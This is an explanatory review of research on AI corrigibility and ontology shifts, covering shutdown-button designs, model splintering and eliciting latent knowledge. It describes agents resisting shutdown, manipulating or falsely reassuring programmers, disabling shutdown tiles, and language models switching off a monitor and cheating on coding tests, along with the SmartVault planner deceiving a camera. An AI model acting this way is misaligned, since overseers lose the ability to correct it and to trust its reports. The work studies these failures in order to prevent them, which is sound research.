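Soares and colleagues then study a small case in which an agent acts once, the programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. They want the agent to shut down if someone presses the button, to have no incentive to prevent or cause the press, to build only agents that also obey the shutdown button, and otherwise to pursue its normal goal. An obvious design gives the agent its normal utility if nobody presses the button, and a fixed utility for shutting down if somebody does. They prove that the agent will manipulate the programmers if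 the utility for shutting down is too low or too high.

Some made-up numbers show why. Suppose the diamond maker will produce 100 diamonds if nobody stops it. If it works honestly, there is a 50% chance that the programmers will press the button. It could spend one diamond's worth of effort on falsely reassuring them, which would cut that chance to 10%, or on alarming them, which would raise it to 90%. The agent's expected utility depends on the payoff for shutting down:

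| Payoff for shutting down | Work honestly | Reassure falsely | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 89.1 | 9.9 |
| 100 | 100 | 99.1 | 99.9 |
| 200 | 150 | 109.1 | 189.9 |

Only the middle payoff makes honest work the best option, because the agent then expects equally good results whether or not anyone presses the button. But suppose the agent later discovers a method that yields 1,000 diamonds. With the payoff still at 100, honest work is worth 550 and false reassurance about 909. The designer set the payoff correctly for the agent's original abilities, but it became wrong as those abilities grew. Utility indifference, a technique that adjusts the payoff to the agent's own expectations, would avoid this. But an indifferent agent has no particular reason to keep the button working, which is another thing people wanted it to do. The 2015 paper found no design that met every requirement.

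Adding penalties for deception and manipulation to the agent's goal doesn't solve the problem. Soares and colleagues argue that an agent with a reason to mislead its programmers would look for unusual ways of changing their beliefs that fall outside its definition of "deception". A definition that covers every way of misleading people that a weak agent could think of may cover few of those available to a strong agent.

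The designer could also make the agent uncertain about its goal, so that it treats people as a source of information about it. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a dispute about this between MIRI and Stuart Russell's research centre at Berkeley. In the blog's example, an AI trying to satisfy human preferences plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. It isn't sure which colour that is, so it has a reason to ask people about colours but not about paperclips. MIRI's more general objection, known as the problem of fully updated deference, is that an agent that defers to people because they know something it doesn't will do better, by its own standards, if it learns what they know and then stops deferring. If the designers made a mistake in how it learns from people, it will by then have learned the wrong thing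 and have no reason to accept correction.

Some researchers think this asks too much of the agent, because if it had worked out what people want, human corrections would only make things worse. The objection holds if the agent's way of learning leads to the right answer given enough evidence. But people wanted corrigibility partly as insurance in case it doesn't.

### Whether rough corrigibility repairs itself

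The alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2017) is more optimistic in a post also called *Corrigibility*. He describes an agent that acts on its overseer's short-term preferences, including preferences about the agent itself. When the overseer presses the off button, the agent turns off because the overseer wants it to, so its designers don't have to balance its payoffs carefully. Even without a very accurate model of people, the agent can predict that they want it to turn off when they press the button, and that they don't want it to lie to them. Christiano expects such predictions to improve as the agent gets smarter.

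Christiano also argues that a roughly corrigible agent tends to become more corrigible. Even if its idea of its overseer's preferences is slightly wrong, it can tell that the overseer would like it to have a better one. So it will help correct its own errors and try to build successors that share the overseer's preferences rather than its flawed version of them. Designers then only need to get close enough, which Christiano describes as a broad basin of attraction and compares to walking along the bottom of a ravine instead of a balance beam. By contrast, an agent that accepts correction only because it serves its own long-term values could become an adversary if those values were slightly off.

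His argument depends on the agent continuing to understand "correct", "overseer" and "mislead" in roughly the way people do. Suppose the diamond maker asks the programmers about carbon-14 and gives them two true facts: carbon-14 forms the same bonds as other carbon, and a diamond made of it would slowly turn into nitrogen. Suppose it can also predict that they will say yes if they hear about the bonds first and no if they hear about the nitrogen first. It has to put one fact first, so it can't avoid knowingly choosing their answer. For a weaker agent that couldn't predict the answers, "don't manipulate the programmers" meant something like "don't lie to them or threaten them", but the instruction no longer has a clear meaning for this agent.

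If the agent's understanding of manipulation has changed, its efforts to improve itself will follow the changed understanding. Someone on LessWrong compared the basin to a space probe that reprograms itself on instructions sent by radio. Engineers can fix nearly anything on the probe, including the programming language it accepts, as long as it still understands their messages. One bad upload can end that understanding, and nothing on board then restores it. Another user pointed out that the argument would be much stronger if developers could measure corrigibility perfectly, since they could then train against every loss of it. But they can't measure an agent's reasons for acting corrigibly.

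Christiano had already discussed a version of this worry from Yudkowsky, who feared that an AI could seem corrigible while less capable than people, then behave in extreme ways when it reconsidered the same principle at a higher level of intelligence. Christiano replied that corrigibility would be built into how the agent reasoned, so it wouldn't be a principle for the agent to reconsider. This is a reasonable answer to the fear that the agent will reason its way out of corrigibility, but it is less convincing when the concepts used in that reasoning change without the agent reconsidering anything. Christiano does say that small changes to a mind could push it out of the basin, and that learned corrigibility gives no protection if the learning itself is unreliable.

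Others would make corrigibility the agent's only goal. This removes the conflict between corrigibility and making diamond, and an agent that was nearly corrigible might still help people make it fully corrigible. But everything the agent does would then depend on its understanding of correction.

Barnett and Gillen (2024) give a reason to doubt that future systems would start inside the basin. In *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes of Training*, they argue that an AI able to automate large scientific projects must overcome new and varied obstacles, that such an AI would be well described as pursuing goals, and that current training methods would give it goals nobody intended. Overcoming new obstacles would also lead such an AI to form new concepts.

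### A goal that accepts its own replacement

Two recent papers claim to do much of what the 2015 paper couldn't. Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, presents a recipe for turning almost any goal into a corrigible version of itself. It begins, oddly, by giving the agent a free way to refuse changes to its goal. An agent that can refuse at no cost has no reason to spend effort on preventing the request. The agent then gets its reward when it chooses an action, before anything happens. The reward is the agent's own prediction of how well the action would serve the original goal if it refused all changes, plus a small bonus for accepting them:

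*R*_C(*s*, *a*ᵢ) = *Q*_G(*s*, *a*₀) + δ if *i* = 1, and *Q*_G(*s*, *a*₀) if *i* = 0

Here *s* is the current state, *a*₁ is an action taken while accepting changes and *a*₀ is the same action taken while refusing them. *Q*_G is the total future reward the agent expects under the original goal, and δ is the bonus. The agent considers only this immediate reward.

In Hudson's running example, an agent has to cross a tile that may trigger a shutdown request, and it could first make a detour to press a button that disables the tile. Suppose the direct route is worth 20 points and the detour 16, the tile triggers a request half the time, and the bonus is 2:

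| Action | Value under the original goal | Value under the new goal |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route, refusing shutdown | 20 | 20 |
| Direct route, accepting shutdown | 10 | 22 |
| Detour to the button, refusing shutdown | 16 | 16 |
| Detour to the button, accepting shutdown | 16 | 18 |

Under the original goal, the agent goes straight there and refuses to shut down. If the designer forbids refusal, it makes the detour. Under the new goal, it goes straight there and accepts shutdown.

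Hudson proves that this keeps the chance of an update from changing which actions are best, for any goal that doesn't value its own survival. The agent also performs as well as the original until a request arrives, if its actions have the same effects whichever goal motivates them. An extension covers any new agents it builds, but assumes that the designer already knows which actions would create incorrigible ones. If blocking updates took no effort or resources, the new goal wouldn't discourage the agent from doing it, so designers have to ensure that disrupting the update system takes at least a little of either. A more capable agent might find ways to disrupt it that take less.

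Hudson tested the recipe by training small neural networks in a grid with two shutdown tiles that each sent a request 90% of the time. One tile was a designated channel, a route through which the agent is supposed to accept updates, and the other wasn't. When both were active, agents with the new goal accepted the designated shutdown in 89% of 64 training runs, about as often as the tile allowed, compared with 6% for ordinary training. In a second grid, where picking certain fruit triggered a request to change the agent's goal, these agents accepted in 95% to 98% of cases.

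A test on three language models is weaker evidence. The models had to pass coding tests that they could pass only by cheating, and a monitor would block their code if it caught them planning to cheat. They could run a command to turn the monitor off, and they did so 73% of the time on average. With the corrigible version of the goal in the prompt, this fell to 1%. But that prompt told them to act as though they would disable the monitor "without actually disabling the monitor", so the result mostly shows that the models followed an instruction. They still cheated about 92% of the time, as they had been told to.

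The recipe assumes that the designated channels keep their meaning. Hudson's mathematics includes a function that determines, for any state of the world, whether an update came through a designated channel. This is easy in the grid, because he built both tiles. In a company, the channel might be "an instruction from the safety team", and the agent would have to recognise the safety team after a reorganisation, or after its own concepts had changed. A mistake could be serious. In the first grid, the agent was meant to disable the tile that wasn't designated, and an agent that no longer recognised a legitimate request could likewise treat it as an obstacle.

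### Five values in order of priority

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) replaces the agent's single goal with five scores. In order of priority, they reward the agent for waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and being useful. The agent maximises a weighted sum of these scores, with weights far enough apart that doing well on lower priorities can't make up for failing at a higher one.

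For example, suppose usefulness ranges from −10 to 10 and has a weight of 1. In the simplest case, weights of 43, 23, 22 and 21 for the other four meet the paper's conditions. If the agent acts without approval, its approval score falls from +1 to −1 and it loses 86 points. By the paper's accounting, it could gain at most 85 points in return (44 for truthfulness, 21 for reversibility and 20 for usefulness), so it waits.

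Nayebi proves that in a single round, an agent that maximises this sum perfectly will wait for approval, leave the switch alone, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects and only then pursue its task. Another theorem covers many rounds and allows for small errors in the learned scores. It limits the probability that the agent ever acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible.

This second guarantee is much weaker than it sounds. The theorem requires the safety margins between the weights to exceed a quantity that grows as the agent values future rewards more. Together, the stated conditions imply that a reward one round later must count for less than a ninth as much as one now. The limit on failures also multiplies the errors in the learned scores by a factor that grows with the number of rounds and, for any agent that meets the conditions, exceeds 400 million after ten rounds.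 The theorem therefore rules out little unless those errors are tiny, and the main paper reports no experiments that measure them.

The paper also assumes that the scores keep their meaning. The errors have to stay small in every possible history, including those in which the agent has acquired new concepts. Nayebi describes the remaining problem as the ordinary machine-learning one of collecting enough data and generalising from it, but ontology shifts make generalising harder. In the formal model, each sentence the agent can utter is true in a fixed set of states, so the meaning of "true" can't change. Even then, the truthfulness score would allow either way of asking about carbon-14, because both contain only true sentences.

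Another theorem shows that no program can determine, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever break these rules, although checking a limited number of steps is feasible. Nayebi proposes that any agents the original agent builds should inherit the five scores word for word. But if a new agent has a different world model, someone still has to find what "approval" and "off switch" refer to in it.

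## Red cubes and blue eggs: when to ask people again

Before an agent can refer unclear cases to people, it has to recognise them. Stuart Armstrong proposes a way to do this in *Generalised models*, a sequence of posts he began in 2020. He calls the underlying problem model splintering, which occurs when a concept that was clear in an old world model can be extended to a new one in several conflicting ways.

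His main example, borrowed from Yudkowsky, involves two kinds of object. Rubes are smooth red cubes that stay dark at night, and bleggs are furred blue eggs that glow. People label a batch of these objects and train a system to pick out the rubes. In that batch, color, shape, texture and glow always go together, so the system could get every label right by using only one of them. Then it is given a cube that is red and dark but furred.

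### How one reward becomes several

Armstrong defines a model as M = {F, E, Q}. F is a set of features, such as colour and texture. E is the set of environments the model covers, each described by its features. Q gives the probability of some facts given others, for example that an object is smooth given that it is red.

A refinement is a new model, M\*, that covers at least the same environments and is better by some standard, such as accuracy. It comes with a map *q* from new environments to the corresponding old ones, the same direction as de Blanc's φ. Suppose the old model has only colour and texture, and the new one adds shape and glow. Then *q* drops shape and glow, so a "red, smooth, dark cube" becomes "red, smooth".

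The old reward function *R* gives a point for each red object. A refactoring of *R* is a reward function *R*\* in the new model that gives the same score wherever *q* applies:

*R*\*(*e*\*) = *R*(*q*(*e*\*))

The old model covers only red, smooth objects and blue, furred ones. A red, furred cube corresponds to neither, so the equation leaves its score open. If each feature counts as 1 when present and 0 when absent, any reward of this form is a refactoring:

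*R*\* = α·red + β·smooth + γ·cube + δ·dark, where α + β + γ + δ = 1

Here are the scores from four of them. The last, with weights of −1, 0.5, 1 and 0.5, is one of Armstrong's own examples.

| Object | Colour only | Texture only | All four equally | Cube + half smooth + half dark − red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rube | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ordinary blegg | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red, furred, dark cube | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
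| Blue, smooth, dark cube | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 2 |

All four rewards fit every label people gave. The last one even lowers an object's score for being red, which causes no trouble as long as the features occur together. But it gives a blue cube twice the score of a rube, so an agent trying to maximise it would have a reason to paint rubes blue.

New features don't always splinter a reward. If the new model only divides red into red and reddish purple, and smooth cubes come in both shades, it is still clear which objects to count.

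The equation also allows absurd refactorings, such as "count every red object except this one". If those counted, any new object would splinter any reward. Armstrong therefore considers only natural refactorings, roughly those that someone could state simply using the new model's features. He admits that "simply" is loose and treats splintering as a matter of degree.

In episode 18 of the podcast AXRP (2022), the host Daniel Filan asks Armstrong to consider someone who wants a high bank balance. That goal could also be extended to wanting a high balance until the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length and a low one afterwards. The blockchain reaches a new length nearly every day, so there is always another such alternative. Armstrong agrees that models splinter constantly, but says human values rarely reverse for no reason and people would reject such a reversal if asked. That seems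 a fair answer, but it means someone has to give the system a good deal of knowledge about human values before it can tell which ambiguities matter.

### When to ask and when to hold back

Human judgements are slow and expensive to collect, so a system should ask for them where they will help most. Armstrong suggests asking when natural refactorings disagree. The system can sort an ordinary rube without help, because every candidate refactoring gives it a score of 1, but it should ask about the red, furred cube, where the refactorings disagree.

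Some questions eliminate more candidates than others. Suppose the candidates are colour only, texture only, shape only and glow only. If people say that the red, furred, dark cube is a rube, that answer rules out only the texture candidate. If the system instead asks about a red, smooth egg that glows, either answer rules out two candidates, and one more well-chosen question identifies the right one.

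AIXI has no way to detect when it should ask people again. If its observations stopped fitting classical physics, it would reweight its programs as usual, and its algorithm wouldn't distinguish this change from any other.

If nobody is available to answer, the system can act cautiously. Armstrong complains that other designs for cautious agents have a setting for caution but no good guide to when to raise it. He would raise it when the reward splinters. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), which combines questions to people with cautious planning, tries two ways of scoring an uncertain outcome. One takes the lowest score from any candidate, and the other subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average. For scores of 1, 0 and 0.75, the first method gives 0, and the second gives about 0.40 if the multiple is 1. An ordinary rube gets 1 either way, so a cautious robot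 would collect ordinary rubes first.

That work builds on Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, who treat the reward a designer writes down as evidence of what she wants. They assume that she is more likely to write a particular reward if it leads to good behaviour in the environment she had in mind:

P(*w̃* | *w*\*, *M̃*) ∝ exp(β × expected true reward in *M̃*)

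Here *w̃* is the set of weights she wrote for features such as grass and dirt, *w*\* is the set that captures what she really wants, and *M̃* is her training environment. The expected true reward is the reward *w*\* would give to the behaviour that *w̃* produces there. The number β represents how good a designer she is. If the training environment has no lava, a designer who hates lava and one who loves it would be equally likely to write the same reward, so the agent learns nothing about the right weight for lava and remains uncertain about it.

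Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea in a grid world where a robot had to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. The designer's map had only target, dirt and grass, but the test map also had lava. A robot that took the written reward literally drove through the lava, while one that treated the reward as evidence of what the designer wanted went round. In another test, some squares registered as grass on one sensor and as the target on another. The literal robot went to those squares, and the cautious one went to a square that registered as the target on both. In the hardest versions, the cautious robot had no lava detector and worked from raw observations, but it still avoided the lava.

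This is old work on small maps, and the caution can rule out safe options. A robot that avoids lava because it has never seen any would also avoid a safe footbridge if it had never seen one. It would have to ask someone or risk crossing to find out that the bridge is safe.

Comparing candidates also can't detect the importance of features that never varied in training. Armstrong imagines a system that learns to tell happy people from sad ones and then replaces people with humanoid robots. Both the happy and the sad examples were human, so the labels don't show that being human matters. He suggests adding a multiple of log *Q*(*e*) to the reward, so that environments the old model considers unlikely score worse. If the old model gave an environment a probability of one in a thousand, its score would fall by 6.9 times the chosen multiple. Armstrong thinks this is almost certainly too restrictive,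 since it could penalise a system for acting after the training period ended. People would have to specify which features may change, which means anticipating many of the situations the method was supposed to handle.

### Checking against the original labels

Armstrong shows why checking for splintering at each update, by comparing the new model with the previous one, can fail. Suppose that in training every red object is a cube and every blue object is an egg, and that the system at first registers only colour. It then starts work in a wider environment where colour and shape are unrelated. Its reward carries over in only one natural way, because red objects are the only thing it can count.

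Later the system also starts to register shape. By now its reward clearly means "count red objects", including red eggs, so again there is only one natural refactoring. Neither update reveals a problem, although the people who labelled the training objects may have meant cubes. If the system compared its final model directly with the original training environment, it would find that "count red objects" and "count cubes" both fit the labels. Armstrong therefore wants every check to compare the new model with that original environment.

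Developers have to keep photographs or other raw data along with the labels, so that they can describe the objects again using the new features. For example, a record that object 12 was "red" and "a rube" doesn't include its shape.

Modern systems often go through several stages of training, and *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that comparatively little is known about how such sequences affect the goals an agent pursues in unfamiliar environments. It tested agents from more than 100 training pipelines, each in over 250 environments unlike those used in training, with the aim of predicting an agent's behaviour in new environments from its training pipeline. If developers could make such predictions reliably, they could ask people about the ambiguous cases before releasing the system.

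### When people have no answer to give

In Yudkowsky's example, rubes contain palladium and bleggs contain vanadium. If the factory manager wants palladium, she can easily answer a question about the furred cube by telling the system to check what is inside. More feedback helps here because she had an answer all along but never needed to give it. Armstrong distinguishes this from cases in which the human concept has itself splintered, where more feedback can't reveal a preference because people don't have one.

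One of his examples is an ancient Greek AI that Homer has programmed to increase people's honour. Honour has meant reputation, chastity, a code of conduct, a right to precedence and a readiness to take revenge. People in cultures built around honour probably felt it was a single, clear thing. Homer could have judged many cases in his own world, but he had no settled view on which of these meanings mattered most when they diverged.

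Armstrong expects the same to happen to the concept of happiness. A happy person today usually has friends, good health, a sense of identity and continuous experience. He thinks the question of whether a being without continuous experience could be happy has no existing answer, and that people will have to choose one. In the AXRP interview he adds that human rights have been fairly easy to extend because the line between humans and other animals is clear, and that this would have been harder if Neanderthals had survived in large numbers.

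People asked about such a case will often give an answer anyway. The system may then record a new decision as a long-held preference, even though a different wording could have produced the opposite answer, as with the carbon-14 diamond. Developers could get some warning of this by asking the same question in several ways. It also matters whom the system asks, and finding the right people leads to the same regress that the diamond maker faced.

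When people have no answer, Armstrong tentatively suggests compromising between the candidates, with diminishing returns for each. Nobody knows how many lives the *Mona Lisa* is worth, but most plausible answers lead to a world with both art and people. He acknowledges that compromise works badly when the candidates are directly opposed, for example when suffering is good according to one and bad according to another.

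### Finding the right candidates

Armstrong regards asking a human as a stopgap for current systems. He told AXRP that one of the bigger challenges is getting a system to include the right extension of a concept among its candidates. If a system is choosing between making videos of happy people and making people happy, he thinks most of the problem is solved. Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman use the term "concept extrapolation" for the general task of carrying a concept from one world model to another, and "value extrapolation" when the concept is a goal or a value.

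The number of possible extensions is huge even in simple cases. Suppose a system learns to tell pictures of a 0 above a 0 from pictures of a 1 above a 1. People see two features it could use, the upper digit and the lower digit, but it could also use any curve of any digit. If the system later sees many unlabelled pictures of a 0 above a 1, it can work out without new labels that the useful candidates are "go by the upper digit" and "go by the lower digit".

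In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to a video game whose only reward comes from collecting a coin. They trained an ordinary agent on 100,000 levels that all had the coin at the far right. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still ran right and often ignored the coin.

Their own agent used a method called ACE. It explored 50 of the new levels, recording the first 50 steps in each, and received no rewards there. It then produced two candidate goals, reaching the right-hand end and getting the coin. One version pursued the average of the two. For another, a person looked at a picture representing each goal and chose the coin. The researchers then tested the agents on 50,000 levels:

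| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random choice of moves to the right | 55.50% |
| Ordinary trained agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, average of both goals | 65.42% |
| ACE, after one human choice | 71.70% |

Generating the candidates and averaging them added about 6.3 percentage points to the ordinary agent's score, and having a person choose between them added about the same again. The human choice therefore helped considerably, though the person could choose the coin only because ACE had offered it. According to the paper's abstract, the method uses no new reward information, which is hard to reconcile with its best result, since that depended on the human choice. Armstrong and colleagues also trained the agent that achieved this result for another 100,000 steps on the new kind of level, using its own estimate of the reward. The ordinary agent didn't get this extra training.

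The evidence has other limits. ACE is proprietary, and several of the researchers worked for the company that developed it. They didn't test an agent trained with the true reward on the new levels, so it isn't clear how close 71.70% is to the best possible score. But they found that the ACE agent would go back for a coin in a place where the ordinary agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall.

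Developers can sometimes avoid the ambiguity by varying the training data. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the coin experiment and found that placing the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level during training was enough for the agent to find it anywhere in later tests. This takes less work than asking people later, but developers have to guess which features that appear together in training will later appear separately.

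*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) automates part of that guess. A second program keeps changing the training situations to maximise the agent's regret, which is the gap between the reward it gets and the most it could have got. An agent that runs past a coin in the middle of a level has high regret, so the program should produce more levels like that. The paper reports that this helps prevent misgeneralisation. It also notes that training against the lowest expected reward, instead of the highest regret, can still go wrong if some situations offer little reward to any agent.

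Regret training needs a correct reward in every situation the program generates, so it works better for rewards based on coins than for rewards based on honour. The paper also mentions 2024 research on agents that detect unfamiliar situations and can accept a penalty to ask an expert what to do. This is closer to Armstrong's idea of asking when the reward splinters.

### Objections from readers

One reader of Armstrong's post argued that it mixes up a new environment, like the cleaning assistant's swimming pool, with a changed model, like the assistant's later grasp of chemistry. In the reader's view, a system causes splintering itself by changing its model. Armstrong asked why the distinction mattered, since a solution to one problem might also help with the other. The reader replied that the two are prevented differently. A developer can control the environment or detect unfamiliar inputs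 to prevent problems with new environments, but has toRestrict how the model changes to prevent splintering. They agreed that the remedies might be much the same once something had gone wrong.

The reader seems right about prevention. Armstrong's example could be either problem, depending on whether the system already registered texture when it met the furred cube. If it did, only the environment is new. The reader also pointed out that in most neural networks the formal set of features never changes, because all learning happens in the parameters. Anyone applying Armstrong's definitions to such a network has to decide what counts as one of its learned features.

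The same reader warned that no measure of uncertainty would catch every dangerous case in advance, and asked how optimistic Armstrong was. Armstrong replied that he was more interested in automating how a system gets through such situations. He saw detection as one part of that, and as a matter of degree. His reply doesn't fully answer the worry, because sometimes all the natural candidates agree on a wrong answer. Another reader imagined a factory manager who keeps one rube and one blegg in a display case for visitors. Every sensible refactoring classifies the displayed rube correctly, so a sorting robot would have no reason to ask before taking it away.

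A reader of Armstrong's later post with Gorman asked how splintering differs from underspecification, the problem that many different models can fit the same data about equally well. The two ideas overlap a great deal, but Armstrong adds a focus on the change from one model to the next, and therefore on when a system should ask people again.

Even then, fresh answers can't rule out every candidate, because one possible goal is to pick out whatever people would call a rube, and every answer people give fits that goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) makes a similar point about a system that learns from a human engineer's labels. Even if every label is correct, training doesn't determine whether the system learns to predict the correct label or the one the engineer would give. If someone disguised a blegg well enough to fool the labellers, they would label it incorrectly,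 and asking them would favour the wrong goal of predicting their labels.

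## The SmartVault: answers trained only where people can check them

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) presents a thought experiment about an AI that could learn either to report the truth or to report what its labellers would believe. The AI guards a diamond in the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery for stopping thieves. The owner can watch the diamond through a camera but can't operate the machinery, so the AI operates it for her.

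The system chooses its actions using a predictor, a trained model that takes the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the footage the camera would show if the system took those actions. A reward model learns from people's ratings of predicted footage, and the system searches for actions whose predicted footage would score highly. A plan may involve thousands of small adjustments to doors, locks and lights, but nobody has to understand them. The owner only needs to see that the diamond is still there at the end.

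Some plans would produce good footage without protecting the diamond. Suppose the best real defence keeps the diamond in place 95% of the time, while putting a picture of the diamond in front of the camera gives perfect footage 99% of the time. The system will choose the picture if its search finds that option, and a more thorough search is more likely to find it. Christiano and colleagues think it would be sensible for the owner to install more cameras, but a clever enough planner might fool those too. The researchers would rather not have to keep adding sensors to guard against the security system itself.

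The predictor may offer a solution. It can forecast perfect footage from a blocked camera only if its world model somehow includes the picture in front of the lens. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training a system to report information like this, which its world model contains but the people asking can't observe. In the SmartVault, developers would attach a reporter, an extra piece of network that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the answer was no, the owner could reject the plan without knowing how the trick worked.

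### Two reporters with the same marks

To train the reporter, developers need questions whose answers they know. They could let a weak AI run the vault for a while, so that people can follow everything it does. It might sometimes tamper with the camera, but so clumsily that anyone watching would notice. Let's assume people label all these episodes correctly.

At least two kinds of reporter would fit the labels. A direct translator answers from what the predictor's world model implies. If the predictor recorded what is at each point in space, for example, the translator would search those points for the diamond and convert its coordinates into a human category, such as "in the vault" or "in a thief's bag". A human simulator uses only the actions and the footage to work out what a person who saw them would believe.

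| Situation | In the training data? | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can check, diamond safe | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| People can check, diamond stolen | Yes | No | No |
| People can't check, diamond stolen | No | No | Yes |

Both reporters score perfectly in training, no matter how many examples of the first two situations people label. The third situation arises once a more capable system runs the vault. Developers can't simply add it to the training data, because people would label it "yes".

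As with the disguised blegg, if any labels were wrong, the developers would be correcting the reporter for giving true answers. This would favour the human simulator, which reproduces the mistakes in the labels.

### Better labels, until the diamond disappears

Christiano and colleagues test ideas through a game in which a builder proposes a way to train the reporter and a breaker describes a case where that method would fail. One plausible case defeats a proposal, even if it's unlikely, because they want a method that keeps working however capable the system becomes. Their counterexamples therefore show what could go wrong, but give little evidence of how often it would.

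The builder might start by having one person run the vault and try to fool others who are watching, then supply the labels. Suppose the camera software has a hundred flaws a person could discover. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds no problem there and concludes that the diamond is safe. A reporter that simulated this observer would now be marked wrong.

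But the reporter could instead simulate a very patient observer who checks all hundred flaws. It would get full marks again. It would still fail later if a stronger system corrupted the camera's memory by exploiting a fact about transistors that no person knows, because that flaw wouldn't be on the observer's list.

AI assistants could help people learn the missing physics. The breaker replies that ordinary training might find a useful pattern with far fewer resources than anyone would need to explain it. For instance, a network that predicts how proteins fold may take far fewer resources to train than one that can also teach people why they fold that way. Christiano and colleagues want a method that needs only slightly more resources than training the system without it, partly so that developers have less reason to take the risky option. Within that limit, people's understanding might never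 catch up with the AI's.

The builder next proposes that people stop trying to discover the physics for themselves and adopt whatever world model makes the best predictions. In the thought experiment, the person's world model and the predictor's are both networks of variables, or nodes, linked by probabilities. A search would look for the changes to the person's network that most improve its predictions. Ideally, it would add nodes for transistors and leave "diamond" and "thief" as they were, so that people could use the improved network to label the difficult cases.

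In the ontology mismatch counterexample, the best network may not contain those familiar nodes. People could then predict the footage very well but couldn't use the network to tell whether there is a diamond in the room. Or a node might keep its old name but have a new meaning, which Christiano and colleagues consider just as bad, or worse if nobody notices.

This makes the SmartVault an ontology problem as well as a capability gap. It also makes re-specification, or asking people again, difficult, because the owner can't tell which part of the new world model corresponds to her question. She knows exactly what she wants and, unlike the diamond maker's programmers, doesn't have to decide whether carbon-14 counts.

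She might still find it with enough time. Christiano and colleagues compare this to aliens handing over the code for a simulation that contains our whole world. It could take people tens of thousands of years to discover the underlying rules by themselves. With the code and a video of its output, they might match the two within a few years, and the right match might be obvious once they found it. But the builder has to say how people would recognise the right match in any world model, and a human simulator could also look convincing.

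### Why new physics is the easier case

The corridor and diamond maker examples of ontology shift are fairly simple, as is a mismatch between a system that represents atoms and people who think in solid objects. Christiano and colleagues find the atoms mismatch useful for building examples, but they don't consider such a deep physical mismatch very likely. If it happened, people would be in a relatively good position, because scientists are used to working out how a new theory accounts for the things an old one described. A suitable training penalty might also pick out the right translation between the system's concepts and people's fairly easily.

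A system might also use more general concepts than ours. It could predict long-term social trends from principles about how ideas spread, without representing what any individual believes or wants. It would still predict what individuals say quite well, so a reporter could give convincing answers about them by simulating people.

They worry most about mismatches with no such simple description. Their reason is that researchers looking inside existing language models can recognise some of the structures but not many others. A model might mix rules of thumb with particular facts, or rely on a tangle of correlations that captures something real but doesn't divide into anything a person would call a concept. This is an argument from ignorance, as they more or less admit. They also think language models may mostly use human concepts that researchers haven't yet identified.

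To keep the problem manageable, "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" covers only plain questions about clear cases. Quickly swapping the diamond for a fake is clearly theft. If a thief replaced the diamond's atoms one at a time over many years, people could reasonably disagree about whether it was still the same diamond, so a reporter that got this wrong wouldn't count as failing.

One critic doubted that a system could recognise the unclear cases without knowing a good deal about human values. Suppose a robot surgeon's plan would turn a pet dog into its molecular mirror image. The dog would seem healthy but starve, because it couldn't digest any food on Earth, whereas a mirror-image diamond would be fine. So the system has to know what people value about dogs and diamonds to tell when "healthy" needs a second question and "in the vault" doesn't. The objection seems right for unfamiliar changes like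 this one, but it doesn't affect the many cases where a thief has simply taken the diamond.

### Penalising complexity

If the labels can't separate the two reporters, developers could penalize something besides errors, such as complexity. Since neither reporter makes errors in training, the penalty would select the simpler one.

At first this favours the direct translator. A human simulator has to contain a person's entire world model and a way of reasoning with it. A direct translator only needs to record where each human concept appears in the predictor, without explaining how the things those concepts refer to affect one another. Developers could simplify it further by training a separate reporter for a single question, such as where the diamond is.

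However, the size of the human simulator depends on the person, while the size of the direct translator depends on the predictor. Suppose we measure complexity by the number of pages it would take to write each reporter down. These numbers are made up:

| Predictor | Direct translator | Human simulator | Simpler reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 20 pages | 100 pages | Direct translator |
| Medium | 80 pages | 100 pages | Direct translator |
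| Large | 300 pages | 100 pages | Human simulator |

The translator might grow because the predictor describes a room first in terms of solid objects, then molecules, then atoms, then fields. Each change adds a layer between the predictor's nodes and a question like "How many people are in the room?" Christiano and colleagues admit that this example isn't very realistic and that the number of layers couldn't grow forever, but they think other mismatches could have the same effect.

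A developer who tested the penalty on the small and medium predictors would find that it worked. If she then retrained the reporter for the large predictor with the same penalty and the same correct labels, she could get a human simulator without seeing any change in the reporter's training score.

Penalising computation instead of complexity is more promising. To answer a question, a human simulator has to run inference in a person's world model, while a direct translator can reuse computation the predictor has already done. This advantage might last as the predictor grows, but it disappears if the training questions are easy for a person to reason about, because the simulator then needs little computation. Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out that a clever set of questions would keep the advantage.

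Developers could also penalise the reporter for waiting until the predictor has computed the final footage. A direct translator can answer "no" as soon as the predictor has represented the theft, and only a human simulator should need to know what the camera will show. The breaker replies with a thief who first sets the camera to replay old footage and then decides whether to steal the diamond. The predictor can then compute that the owner will believe the diamond is safe before it computes whether the thief takes it. A reporter penalised for waiting would score well by answering "yes" at that point.

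### A chain of reporters

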